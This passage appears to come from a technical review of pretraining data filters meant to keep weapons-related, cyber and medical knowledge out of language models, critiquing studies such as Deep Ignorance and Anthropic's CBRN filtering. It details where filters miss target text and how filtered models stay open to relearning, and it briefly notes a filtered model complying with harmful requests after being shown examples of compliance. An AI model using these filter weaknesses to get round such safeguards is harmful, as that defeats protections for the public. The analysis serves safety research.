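O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on held-out labelled documents. On papers from the WMDP collections and rewritten versions of them, its recall was 98.02% and precision 58.28%. When they added web documents labelled by Llama, recall was 98.21% and precision fell to 44.02%. They conclude that the filter probably removes the vast majority of target documents.

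The recall figure is weaker evidence about web text than it appears. All the web documents in the test came from the group that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. The first test had 9,782 target documents, and adding 1,027 certain hits is enough to raise recall from 98.02% to 98.21%. The figure shows that the blocklist recognises scientific papers like those used to build it, but not how much target text on the web uses fewer than two of the blocked terms, as the forum answer about dying cell cultures in the previous section might.

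The same labels give a rough estimate of precision on the web. Llama labelled roughly 75,000 flagged web documents and classed 8,538 of them, or about 11%, as target text. If those documents are a fair sample, about 30 million of the 34.5 million web documents that the strictest filter withholds are benign, even though Llama was instructed to count borderline cases as target text. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier also withholds about 11% of the flagged documents. This is consistent with the estimate but doesn't independently confirm it, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

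Over-removal is also high for general biology, the closest legitimate subject. The benign documents in the first test were mostly general biology papers and rewritten versions of them. The blocklist's precision of 58.28% on that test implies that it flagged slightly more than half of the benign documents. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They did not measure recall or precision on the actual training corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

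### What the filters removed

Most of the documents withheld from the annealing stage were scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues published a few randomly chosen examples from each source that the classifier withheld at its stricter threshold of 0.0105. The example papers included a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease and a study of molecules in the blood cells of patients with hepatitis B. Both are ordinary medical research, though a broad definition of infectious disease as a topic would cover them.

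Other examples are plainly errors. The classifier withheld a news report about oil prices that mentioned a new COVID-19 variant, and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled during the pandemic. It also withheld a StackExchange question about protecting C# software from reverse engineering, and a set of English-to-French translation exercises, one of which was about drought monitoring. The team suggests that translation tasks may have confused the classifier, which was trained only on English text.

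The two filters agreed on most of the scientific papers and web pages but often disagreed on StackExchange, where most of the withheld documents in the sample looked like false positives. Ruis and colleagues found that StackExchange text influences how models do simple mathematics. If it has as much influence on what they learn about laboratory procedure, a filter that handles StackExchange badly could remove useful benign instruction while missing practical advice relevant to the target capability.

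The team's tests for lost knowledge were least sensitive in the fields where filtering was most likely to remove too much. The team split MMLU into a biology part, made up of high-school and college biology, and a non-biology part. They left virology and medical genetics out of both because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. Virology counted only towards the overall MMLU average, so a baseline could have lost much of its legitimate virology knowledge with little effect on the published scores. The size of the harm this would do to science is disputed.

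### Questions that a model can answer without the biology

Before comparing the baselines, O'Brien and colleagues had to deal with a flaw in the WMDP biology questions: always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, with no knowledge of biology. The filtered models for which the team published full-benchmark scores got only 40% and 41%. A score well above the 25% expected from random guessing therefore doesn't prove that a model was exposed to the target text.

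To find questions that could be answered from the answer choices alone, the team showed three larger language models only the four choices for each question. The models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. The team removed the 405 questions that all three got right, leaving 868 out of 1,273. On the removed questions, the unfiltered model scored 73%, and two of the filtered models still scored 49% and 57%.

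The team also built a cloze version of the test, in which the model is given the question but not the list of choices, so it can't compare them with one another. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and count the most probable as its choice. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without a list, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, which left 1,076.

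Filtered models might also have scored lower because the filter removed exam-style text along with the biology, leaving them unused to the format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training two finished models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, screened with the blocklist. The unfiltered model's score on the 868 questions rose from 43.55% to 45.62%, and a filtered model's rose from 33.87% to 35.83%. Since the gap between them hardly changed, unfamiliarity with the format is unlikely to explain it.

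### The scores at each level of strictness

In each of the two training stages, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data with either the blocklist alone or the blocklist and the classifier (at a threshold of 0.0105), which produced four filtered models. The table shows how these models scored on the cleaned multiple-choice questions, the cloze questions and MMLU. Random guessing scores 25% on all three.

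| Filter in first stage | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |

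Every filter lowered both proxy scores by much more than it lowered MMLU. On the cloze questions, the filters removed nearly all of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, and all four filtered models score close enough to 25% that guessing could account for their results. On multiple choice, the filters removed at most half of the unfiltered model's advantage, and the same four models still score 9 to 12 points above 25%. Whether the filtered models count as lacking the target capability therefore depends partly on the question format.

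The model trained with the strictest filter, which used only the blocklist in both stages, has the lowest cloze score but only the third-lowest multiple-choice score. This filter withholds everything the others do, so its model should have the least target knowledge. The most likely explanation is noise. With 868 questions, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from the choice of questions alone, and the four filtered models span only 2.8 points, or 24 questions. Their cloze scores are similarly close together. The results clearly separate the filtered models from the unfiltered one, but they don't support ranking the filters.

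Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. O'Brien and colleagues repeated several of their attacks on the finished models but report only one pretraining run for each filter. The computation required is a plausible reason, since one run took about five days on 128 high-end processors. Running the filters added less than 1% to that computation.

Some scores also differ between tables in the same paper. On the cleaned multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scores 42.97% in the comparison of filters, 43.20% in a table that separates questions with shortcuts from the rest, and 43.55% in the experiment on exam practice. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scores 47.08% in one table and 51.87% in another. With the lower LAMBADA score, the model trained with the blocklist first and the classifier in annealing averages 1.8 points higher than the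 unfiltered model across four general tests. That advantage shrinks to 0.5 points when recalculated with the scores from the exam-practice table. The evidence better supports the team's claim that filtering did little damage to general abilities than any suggestion that filtering improved them.

Both models with the strict filter in the annealing stage lost about 1.7 points on MMLU, a small loss that is expected because that stage contained most of the science. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post calls the blocklist first and the classifier in annealing the most effective setup, because its MMLU score stayed almost level with the unfiltered model's. The post says the stricter filter reduced WMDP performance "a bit more", which is true of the cloze score and of the average of the two formats but not of the cleaned multiple-choice score.

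### Why the multiple-choice scores stay above 25%

The filtered models may have done better than guessing because some target text got past the filter, or because they worked out answers from permitted biology. They may also still have been using shortcuts on the cleaned set, since the team removed a question only if all three of the larger models answered it correctly without seeing it.

The published percentages let us estimate how much this matters. Llama answered 696 of the original 1,273 questions correctly from the choices alone. Subtracting the 405 removed questions leaves 291 correct out of 868, or 34%. The same calculation gives 29% and 27% for the other two models. So Llama, seeing only the choices, gets about as many of the cleaned questions right as the filtered models do when they also see the questions. This means 25% is too low a reference level for ignorance on this test.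 It doesn't prove that the filtered models relied on shortcuts, because Llama has ten times as many parameters and may have used its biology knowledge to recognise which option was a true statement.

A failed experiment in the same study also suggests that the models were exploiting the format. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget-set papers to contain false biology, then added the results to a filtered model's annealing data. They hoped this would suppress the target knowledge further, but it often raised the model's scores on the proxy tests. False papers shouldn't teach correct facts, so the team suspects that the biological vocabulary helped the model pick up on patterns in the questions. Alternatively, the rewriting may have left some true information in place. Either way, a change of a few points on this benchmark is poor evidence of how much dangerous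 knowledge a model has.

### What a filtered model can still do

The cloze results suggest that the filters kept most of the tested facts out of the models, but the models could still understand and use those facts when given them. In a separate test, O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 questions that Claude had written from abstracts in the forget set. The filtered models performed well when given the relevant abstract with each question. These baselines can therefore serve as a reference for a model that hasn't learned certain facts, but not for one that would be unable to help someone who already has the papers.

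The team also found that the filtered models learned the subject slowly when later trained on biothreat-related papers. This is further evidence that the knowledge was absent from the models and not just suppressed.

Filtering may work less well for other kinds of target. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from a different team, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted further harmful training only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt included examples of compliance. The researchers suggest that filtering can prevent a model from learning precise facts, which come from a small part of the corpus, but not from acquiring a general tendency such as rudeness or willingness to comply. This hypothesis is based on a comparison of quite different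 models. If it is correct, withholding well-chosen data can produce a meaningful baseline for technical knowledge, but there may be no useful baseline for a tendency.

### The filter and the test come from the same papers

The forget set includes the papers used to write WMDP's biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues took the blocklist terms from that set, trained the classifier to recognise papers from it, and then used the questions to measure success. A lower score may therefore show only that the filter found the papers behind the questions.

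The result is nontrivial despite this circularity. The team had to show that a filter built from scientific papers could find related material among hundreds of millions of web documents, and that the model wouldn't learn the same facts from the remaining text. The strictest filter also withheld about 1,400 times as many web documents as there are papers in the forget set, so it removed far more than the sources of the questions.

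The filter and the test can have the same gaps. Suppose making a biological weapon requires a laboratory technique that none of the expert-selected papers discusses. The filter would then have no examples of that technique, and the benchmark would have no questions about it. The baseline could learn the technique from ordinary web pages and still score at chance. The additional test with 1,000 questions doesn't solve this problem, because its questions also came from forget-set abstracts.

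Testing the blocklist on held-back papers doesn't solve this problem either, since the same experts selected them. It would be better to build the filter from papers on only some of the benchmark's topics and then test the model on the others. WMDP divides its biology questions into six categories, including virology and research on viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells). If a filter built without papers on viral vectors still lowered the model's score on questions about them, that would be evidence that the filter covers more than the topics used to build it. Researchers would have to sort the papers by topic themselves, because Li and colleagues did not publish which paper each question came from.

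O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that real deployments need careful boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and that drawing these usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit. "We do not confront this challenge here", they say, and they simply use performance on WMDP as their target. This was a reasonable choice for a study of whether filtering can work at all, and the resulting models are baselines for WMDP-like biology knowledge. Using them as baselines for the ability to help with a biological weapon also requires assuming that the benchmark represents that ability well.

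A later experiment gives some idea of how closely the benchmark is tied to its source papers. In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) selected the 80,000 annealing documents that their classifier rated most likely to be target text. They trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on 150 million tokens of these documents and, separately, on the same amount of text from the WMDP papers. Training on the WMDP papers raised the scores more, especially on cloze questions.

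The team takes this as a sign that the WMDP papers are a demanding test of whether a filtered model can relearn the subject. The result also shows that a high classifier score doesn't measure how much a document teaches. The WMDP papers may contain more of the relevant knowledge per page, or the questions may depend on details specific to the papers they came from. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is correct, a filter could lower the WMDP score by removing a few specific sources and have much less effect on the broader capability.

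### The released models

O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models, including the unfiltered one, the four in the table above and versions saved at the end of the first training stage. Researchers can use the saved versions to separate the effect of filtering web text from the effect of filtering the more scientific annealing data.

The filter names can be misleading. In the main part of the paper, "Weak Filter" means using the blocklist alone in the first stage and the classifier only in annealing. A released model, "e2e-weak-filter", used the classifier in both stages. A third, "extra-weak", also used it in both stages, with a threshold of 0.5. Anyone who uses "the weakly filtered model" as a baseline has to specify which of the three they mean.

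The extra-weak model would be the most informative of the three for choosing a boundary. Its filter removed less than 1% of the web documents, about a ninth as many as the strictest filter, so the model probably lost much less adjacent benign knowledge. If its proxy scores matched those of the stricter models, most of the additional removal would have been unnecessary for this target. If its scores were close to the unfiltered model's, much of the relevant knowledge would have to be in documents that the classifier rated as probably benign. The paper's comparison of filters omits this model, and it is not among the four models that EleutherAI recommends starting with on its *deep ignorance unfiltered* page. But its weights are public, so other researchers can run the test without pretraining another model.

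## Weapons content scored against a written definition of harm

While O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from papers that experts had already selected, a developer can instead write a definition of harmful text and have a classifier score every document against it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used this approach at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data.

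The written definition is called a constitution. Anthropic also uses constitutions to train the classifiers that monitor conversations with its released models. Those classifiers block a narrow class of harmful exchanges and aren't meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. This exemption makes sense for a conversation, but it would matter more in a training corpus, where a model can combine single facts from thousands of documents. Chen and colleagues refer readers to an example constitution in an earlier paper but don't reproduce their own, so outsiders can't tell how it treats such facts.

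### Choosing a classifier

The team tried several ways of scoring a document. The one that took the least compute measured how densely the document used names from a list of CBRN terms that call for caution. FastText, a small, fast program, learned from labelled examples which words and pairs of adjacent words were typical of harmful text. Another method compared how well two language models predicted a document, one ordinary and one specialised in harmful CBRN text. If the specialised model did much better, the document probably resembled the harmful text.

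Two other methods relied on the constitution. In one, the researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, to flag text that violated it. In the other, they fine-tuned a much smaller model on examples labelled harmful or harmless.

The team had no labeled documents for comparing these methods, so they generated some. For harmless documents, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer MMLU questions on chemistry and biology. For harmful ones, they had a version of the same model that did not refuse requests answer CBRN questions from WMDP. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94.

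These figures show how well the classifiers can tell one model's answers to WMDP questions from its answers to MMLU questions. A web corpus contains news, forum posts, patents and scientific papers, which read very differently from a chatbot's exam answers. The prompted classifier may also have had an advantage because it used the same model that wrote the test documents.

Harmful text is also much rarer in a real corpus. Suppose a classifier catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. On an even mix of the two, its F1 is 0.94. If only one document in 1,000 is harmful, it flags about 64 harmless documents for every harmful one it catches. Raising the threshold reduces these errors but lets more harmful text through. Chen and colleagues read samples of the text they flagged in their real data and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. This suggests that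 precision was good, but they would also have had to sample the unflagged text to find out how much the filter missed.

### Why the classifier with the best score made the worst filter

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier. They compared three filters: this classifier alone, the classifier with the list of names, and a two-step filter that added the prompted classifier.

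Adding the list made no consistent difference, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the documents containing those names. Adding the prompted classifier made the filter worse. Models trained on data from the two-step filter did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Real documents may differ so much from the synthetic ones that the test scores were a poor guide to performance on real text. The definition of harm may also have nuances that are hard to put into a prompt but that a classifier can learn from labelled examples. If the second reason is right, what was withheld in this experiment depended as much on the examples as on the constitution, and another team using the same constitution with different examples would withhold different text.

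Neither reason fully explains why the score rose. If the prompted classifier made poor decisions, the filter would miss harmful documents, but the unfiltered model had trained on those documents too, so missing them could not raise the filtered model's score above the unfiltered model's. The increase could come from random variation between training runs or from the documents that replaced those the filter removed. The team drew the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool to keep the number of examples equal, and some of the replacements may have taught useful chemistry or biology.

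### A third of the above-chance score

The team chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% in models that they describe as medium-sized. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction, because they measure accuracy relative to the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

score kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

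The filter removed a third of the above-chance score. On a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered model would get 29 fewer right than the unfiltered one. If each model could answer some questions correctly without guessing and guessed blindly on the rest, the unfiltered model would answer about 11.6% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered one about 7.7%.

The size of the reduction is uncertain. Chen and colleagues give an error of ±0.4 points for each accuracy. If these are independent standard errors, the share removed could plausibly be from 22% to 44%. The ±0.4 figures probably don't cover every source of error, since the choice of questions alone would produce a standard error of about 0.8 points at this accuracy, even with all 3,668 WMDP questions. Part of that error cancels when two models answer the same questions, but variation between training runs does not cancel.

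The filter may also have removed more knowledge than the score suggests. O'Brien and colleagues found that models can answer many WMDP biology questions from the wording of the answer choices alone. If such shortcuts added 3 points to the score of each of Anthropic's two models, the part that came from knowledge would have fallen by about half, from 5.7 points to 2.8.

### What the filtered model can stand in for

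The filtered model is a good control for measuring this particular filter's effect, because each pair of models trained on the same number of examples. It could also be used to test whether reducing exposure changes a behaviour, such as how often a model gives a confident wrong answer about a nerve agent.

The baseline is a poor stand-in for a model that lacks the target capability. Suppose a developer edits the unfiltered model to remove its weapons knowledge, and its accuracy falls to 30.8%, the same as the baseline's. Both models might still retain most of the original's weapons knowledge. An evaluator who treated the match as proof that the knowledge was gone would pass a model that had lost only a third of its above-chance score.

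A stricter threshold might produce a better baseline, but the improvement would be hard to detect with these models. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so even a perfect filter could have lowered the score by no more than that, unless it pushed the model below chance. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 28 points above chance on the biology questions, so filtering could have caused a much larger drop there.

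Chen and colleagues leave two other checks for future work. One would measure how much of the lost capability returns after further training on harmful text, and the other would measure how much returns when a user puts harmful documents in the prompt.

### Why chemistry and biology suffer first

The team drew a curve for each benign subject to show how much of its score the model lost as the filter became stricter. Each point on the curve is a threshold. The vertical axis shows the share of the weapons score that the filtered model kept, and the horizontal axis shows the share of the benign score it kept. A perfect filter would land at 0 on the vertical axis and 1 on the horizontal axis. If the two kinds of knowledge were inseparable, lowering the threshold would reduce both shares equally, and the points would lie on a diagonal.

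For multiple-choice tests, the share kept is the above-chance ratio used earlier. For prose and code, the team measured perplexity, where lower is better, and so they used

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering).

For example, if filtering raises perplexity from 10 to 10.5, the score is 0.95. This isn't directly comparable with a score of 0.95 on multiple-choice questions, because a 5% rise in perplexity and a 5% loss of above-chance accuracy are different amounts of damage.

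When the filter was too aggressive, the main loss was in natural science, measured here by the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU. This is probably because some scientific text overlaps with weapons content. A classifier gives its highest scores to text that is plainly about weapons and middling scores to papers on toxicology, pesticides or infectious disease, so a lower threshold begins to remove those papers too. Novels and most software score very low, so even a strict filter seldom removes them. Allouah and colleagues' formula predicts this pattern.

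Mathematics had the noisiest curve, with scores falling at some thresholds and rising at others. Removing weapons text seems unlikely to improve a model's mathematics, so these swings roughly indicate how much a score can change for reasons unrelated to the filter. Small movements on the other curves may therefore also be noise.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any of the benign tests at the chosen threshold, but they could have missed a small loss. If the natural-science test had 700 questions and the unfiltered model got 40% right, losing a tenth of its above-chance score would mean a drop of 1.5 points, which is less than the standard error of a single model's score (about 1.9 points). The models were also weak at this level of science even without filtering, so the experiment couldn't show what a much more capable model would lose.

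### The dispute over the cost to science

Critics of filtering argue that if developers withhold only text directly about weapons, a model can still learn from ordinary science most of what it needs to help someone build one. To prevent that, they say, developers would have to remove so much chemistry and biology that the model would become much less useful to scientists. The harm to medicine and basic research could then exceed the reduction in risk, especially if other safeguards can catch misuse. Critics add that filtering offers less protection as models become more able to search for information they haven't memorised.

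Anthropic's result fits the first half of this argument, since a filter that didn't measurably reduce benign capabilities left two thirds of the weapons score in place. But the experiment doesn't show how much text a developer would have to withhold to remove the rest. Other publications also describe the two kinds of knowledge as hard to separate. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) lists three obstacles to precise filtering: good labels are expensive, unwanted passages often sit inside benign documents, and many concepts have both harmful and beneficial uses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

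Defenders of filtering reply that the damage to science is a prediction, and that the best public evidence is against it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lost little on school and college biology, even though they scored close to chance on the cloze questions. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that withholding so much harmless text did so little damage, and they came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

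Defenders also point out that not every user has to bear the loss. Most people never ask a model for help with advanced virology, so a developer could give them a filtered model and train a copy further on the withheld text for registered scientists. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because, by its account, serving both groups would require training two separate models. Continuing from the filtered model would avoid a second full training run, and modules that a developer can switch off for some users might too. But neither approach helps scientists who don't register or whom the developer turns away.

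Much of the disagreement is over whether exam questions can detect the loss that a working scientist would notice. There is good reason to doubt that they can, because they mostly cover facts that textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopedias repeat many times. A filter can withhold a tenth of a corpus and still leave hundreds of explanations of how cells divide. The details of how one family of viruses enters a cell might appear in only a few dozen papers, and a strict filter could remove them all. The exam score would hardly change, but a virologist would find the model much less useful.

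Laboratory-style tests come closer to a scientist's daily work. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used questions about troubleshooting unexpected results, finding mistakes in protocols and applying the tacit knowledge that researchers seldom write down. Scores in Meta's April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* show how much results on such tests can differ from results on WMDP. The table covers Meta's Muse Spark, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

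| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 88.4 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 87.3 | 77.5 | 89.9 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 55.7 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 49.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 |

The three models score within 2 points of one another on WMDP biology, but they differ by 12 points on ProtocolQA and by almost 9 on the pathogen test. A filter could likewise leave multiple-choice knowledge nearly unchanged and still make a model worse at practical work. These scores don't show that filtering does this, because the three models differ in far more than their training data. To find out, researchers would have to give laboratory-style tests to a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model, both large enough to do reasonably well on them.

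Even that experiment would not settle the whole dispute. Wallace and colleagues use ProtocolQA to estimate biological risk, although most of their questions are benign. Finding the mistake in a protocol helps both a vaccine researcher and someone growing a pathogen. If filtering lowered the ProtocolQA score by 10 points, one side would count it as a success and the other as damage. Deciding between them requires a judgement about who will use the model and for what, which no baseline can provide.

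### What developers disclose about their filters

To reproduce a boundary, another team would need the written rule, the classifier or the examples behind it, the threshold, the unit of removal and the choice of replacement text. Public documents for released models disclose much less than this.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two open-weight models, describes this filtering in one sentence. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. The card does not define hazardous knowledge, give a threshold or report how much text OpenAI withheld.

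Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which was trained without this cut. Because the two performed similarly on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss should have done worse on the biology tests if the cut had made a difference, but it didn't. They conclude that filtering produced no easy gains, and suggest that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

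This is weak evidence about withholding data altogether. If a corpus states a fact 100 times, halving the data still leaves about 50 statements, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. The two models also weren't matched, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect. The result does show that researchers shouldn't describe a baseline trained on less of the data as one trained without it.

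Developers of the larger closed models describe their filtering in more general terms. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI mentions "rigorous filtering" and gives examples such as personal information and sexual content involving minors. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic describes its data cleaning and filtering methods only as "deduplication and classification". It uses almost the same wording for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in 2026. "Classification" could refer to a weapons filter, a spam filter or a check on writing quality.

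xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes pretraining on "a general purpose data corpus". The safeguards that it lists come afterwards: training the model to refuse, a standing instruction that reminds it of the safety policy, and filters on what users type.

Meta writes that the protections for Muse Spark begin with filtering the data the model learns from. Muse Spark still scored 88.4% on WMDP biology and 85.6% on WMDP chemistry, about the same as its competitors. Meta judged that, without safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities would probably have reached the company's "high risk" category. Whatever the filter withheld, the model learned most of what WMDP tests, so researchers couldn't use it as a baseline model that was never exposed to that knowledge.

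Another team could not rebuild the withheld set from any of these statements. Chen and colleagues published more about their experiment, including the threshold, but a threshold means little without the classifier, because a score of 0.939 can mean different things from different classifiers.

Developers have several reasons to reveal so little. A detailed rule could guide people to the most dangerous literature. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), one interviewee attributes the secrecy to competition and the risk of copyright claims. Developers could still publish how much text they withheld, how much target text they found in a sample of what remained, and how a filtered model compared with an unfiltered one on practical science.

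Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published a comparison of this kind in October 2026, for cyberattacks rather than CBRN weapons. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the corpus for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from the environments in which it trained the model by trial and error. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, and they combine the effects of filtering the corpus and changing the later training. The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor on offensive cyber tasks, so it retained the capability.

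## Medicine removed and biology kept, by document and by token

O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. withheld whole documents, which also removed the benign text in those documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi (Anthropic and Stanford) and Alec Radford (independent), compares this with withholding individual tokens. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and gave larger models proportionally more text. They aimed to remove medical capability while keeping knowledge of biology, an adjacent benign subject.

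Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities. They couldn't afford to train models large enough for those capabilities to be measurable, but a fairly small model can learn enough medicine for a loss of that knowledge to be visible. Models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests after training on FineWeb, a general collection of web pages, so the team used FineWeb-Edu, a subset chosen for educational value.

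### What counted as medicine

Rathi and Radford define medical content as a list of topics that might be useful in a clinic: symptoms, diagnoses and treatments; the medical and pharmaceutical industries; medical devices and procedures; human physiology; virology, immunology, pathology and disease; neurology; and medical genetics. They exclude from this category everyday references to the body, cosmetic surgery, animal behaviour, non-medical biochemistry and genetics, healthcare policy and education, psychiatry and psychology, wellness, public health and epidemiology, and pregnancy and childcare.

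Many texts fall under both lists. The first four in the table below are example documents from the paper, and the last two are invented.

| Text | Reason to withhold it | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| News report on leishmaniasis, a skin disease, spreading in Syria | Describes a disease and its symptoms | Explains the spread by poor waste management, which is public health |
| Study of how to divide resources between two vaccines | Concerns immunity and disease | Models an epidemic, which is epidemiology |
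| Introduction to hallucinogenic drugs | Describes what drugs do to the body | Concerns perception, which is psychology |
| Instructions for spraying *Penicillium* mould on cheese | None, though the genus also gives us penicillin | Non-medical biology |
| Textbook page on how insulin lowers blood sugar | Human physiology | Biochemistry |
| Guide to false positives in cancer screening | Helps a doctor interpret a result | Epidemiology |

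Whoever applies the rule must decide whether a page about insulin counts as "non-medical" biochemistry. The public health exclusion is clearer, but it leaves some medical knowledge in the corpus. A doctor needs to know what a positive screening result means, and a model trained on the filtered corpus could still learn that from epidemiology texts.

Rathi and Radford drew most of the list from the topics in their tests: MedMCQA (questions from Indian medical entrance exams), MedQA-USMLE (questions in the style of the US licensing exam) and the medical subjects in MMLU. The link between filter and test was closer in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter was trained on the papers behind the questions.

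The list also determines what "biology kept" means. Human physiology, immunology and virology are parts of biology, but the list includes them in the target. The team measured biology loss on articles from bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, after removing medical articles and then medical tokens from the remaining ones. A baseline could therefore lose most of its knowledge of immunology without raising its measured biology loss.

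### Labelling tokens with a sparse autoencoder

A token filter needs training examples in which every token has a label, and no such collection existed for medicine. Rathi and Radford produced one by examining the inside of another language model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. As Gemma reads a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild x from a small number of entries in a large dictionary:

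x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, b is a constant, and each f gives the strength of one entry, called a feature, for the current token. Training penalises the network for using many features at once, so nearly all f values are zero for any one token. Because of this, a feature often corresponds to a recognisable subject. The autoencoder in this study has about 16,000 features.

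The labelling had three steps.

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the description was medical. The team dropped features whose descriptions matched their behaviour poorly, which left 600.
2. A token counted as medical if at least two of the 600 features were four or more standard deviations above their mean strength.
3. A token next to a medical token also became medical if at least one of the 600 features was above zero. The team repeated this step until no more labels changed.

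In the invented sentence "A nurse may insert the catheter at home", "catheter" passes the second step if it strongly activates one feature for medical devices and another for hospital procedures. If "the" weakly activates one of these features, it gets a label because it is next to "catheter", and "insert" can then get one because it is next to "the". If "may" and "at" activate none of the 600 features, the labels spread no further. The purpose of the third step is to catch the whole instruction, "insert the catheter", and not only the noun.

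Requiring two features guards against vague ones. One feature, for example, was described only as "references to health and medical information" and could respond to a biochemistry text or a wellness blog. Rathi and Radford chose the settings, including the four standard deviations, mostly by looking at the results.

Claude Sonnet 4 applied the topic list to short descriptions of features, not to the text itself, which makes fine distinctions hard to preserve. If the dictionary has no separate features for clinical medicine and public health, the labels can't separate the two, even if the topic list does.

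### A small classifier for the whole corpus

Running a nine-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute. The team instead used them to label tokens in 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers, and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of those tokens, half medical and half not.

The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to disease or to computer security. Rathi and Radford trained one small language model to read from left to right and another to read from right to left. They joined the two models' representations of each token and fitted a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation into a probability. Half of the small models' training text came from PubMed, a database of medical research, which made the representations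 more useful for this task.

The classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text it had not seen, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a bigger general-purpose model. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which the team describes as noisy, rather than with a doctor's judgment. Still, when Rathi and Radford set several classifiers to withhold exactly 20% of tokens each, the ones with better scores produced better filters.

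They also built a document classifier on the same pair of small models, using document labels from Claude Sonnet 4. Its F1 of 0.941 was higher than the token classifier's, but deciding whether an article is mainly about medicine is easier than marking the medical words in it. In the experiments, the document classifier was the worse filter.

### Three ways to withhold a medical sentence

A document filter drops the whole text, while a token filter keeps the text but treats its medical tokens differently. Rathi and Radford tried two kinds of token filter.

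With loss masking, the model reads a medical token but never practises predicting it. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) writes the training objective as

L = Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) ℓᵢ(zᵢ | z₍<ᵢ₎),

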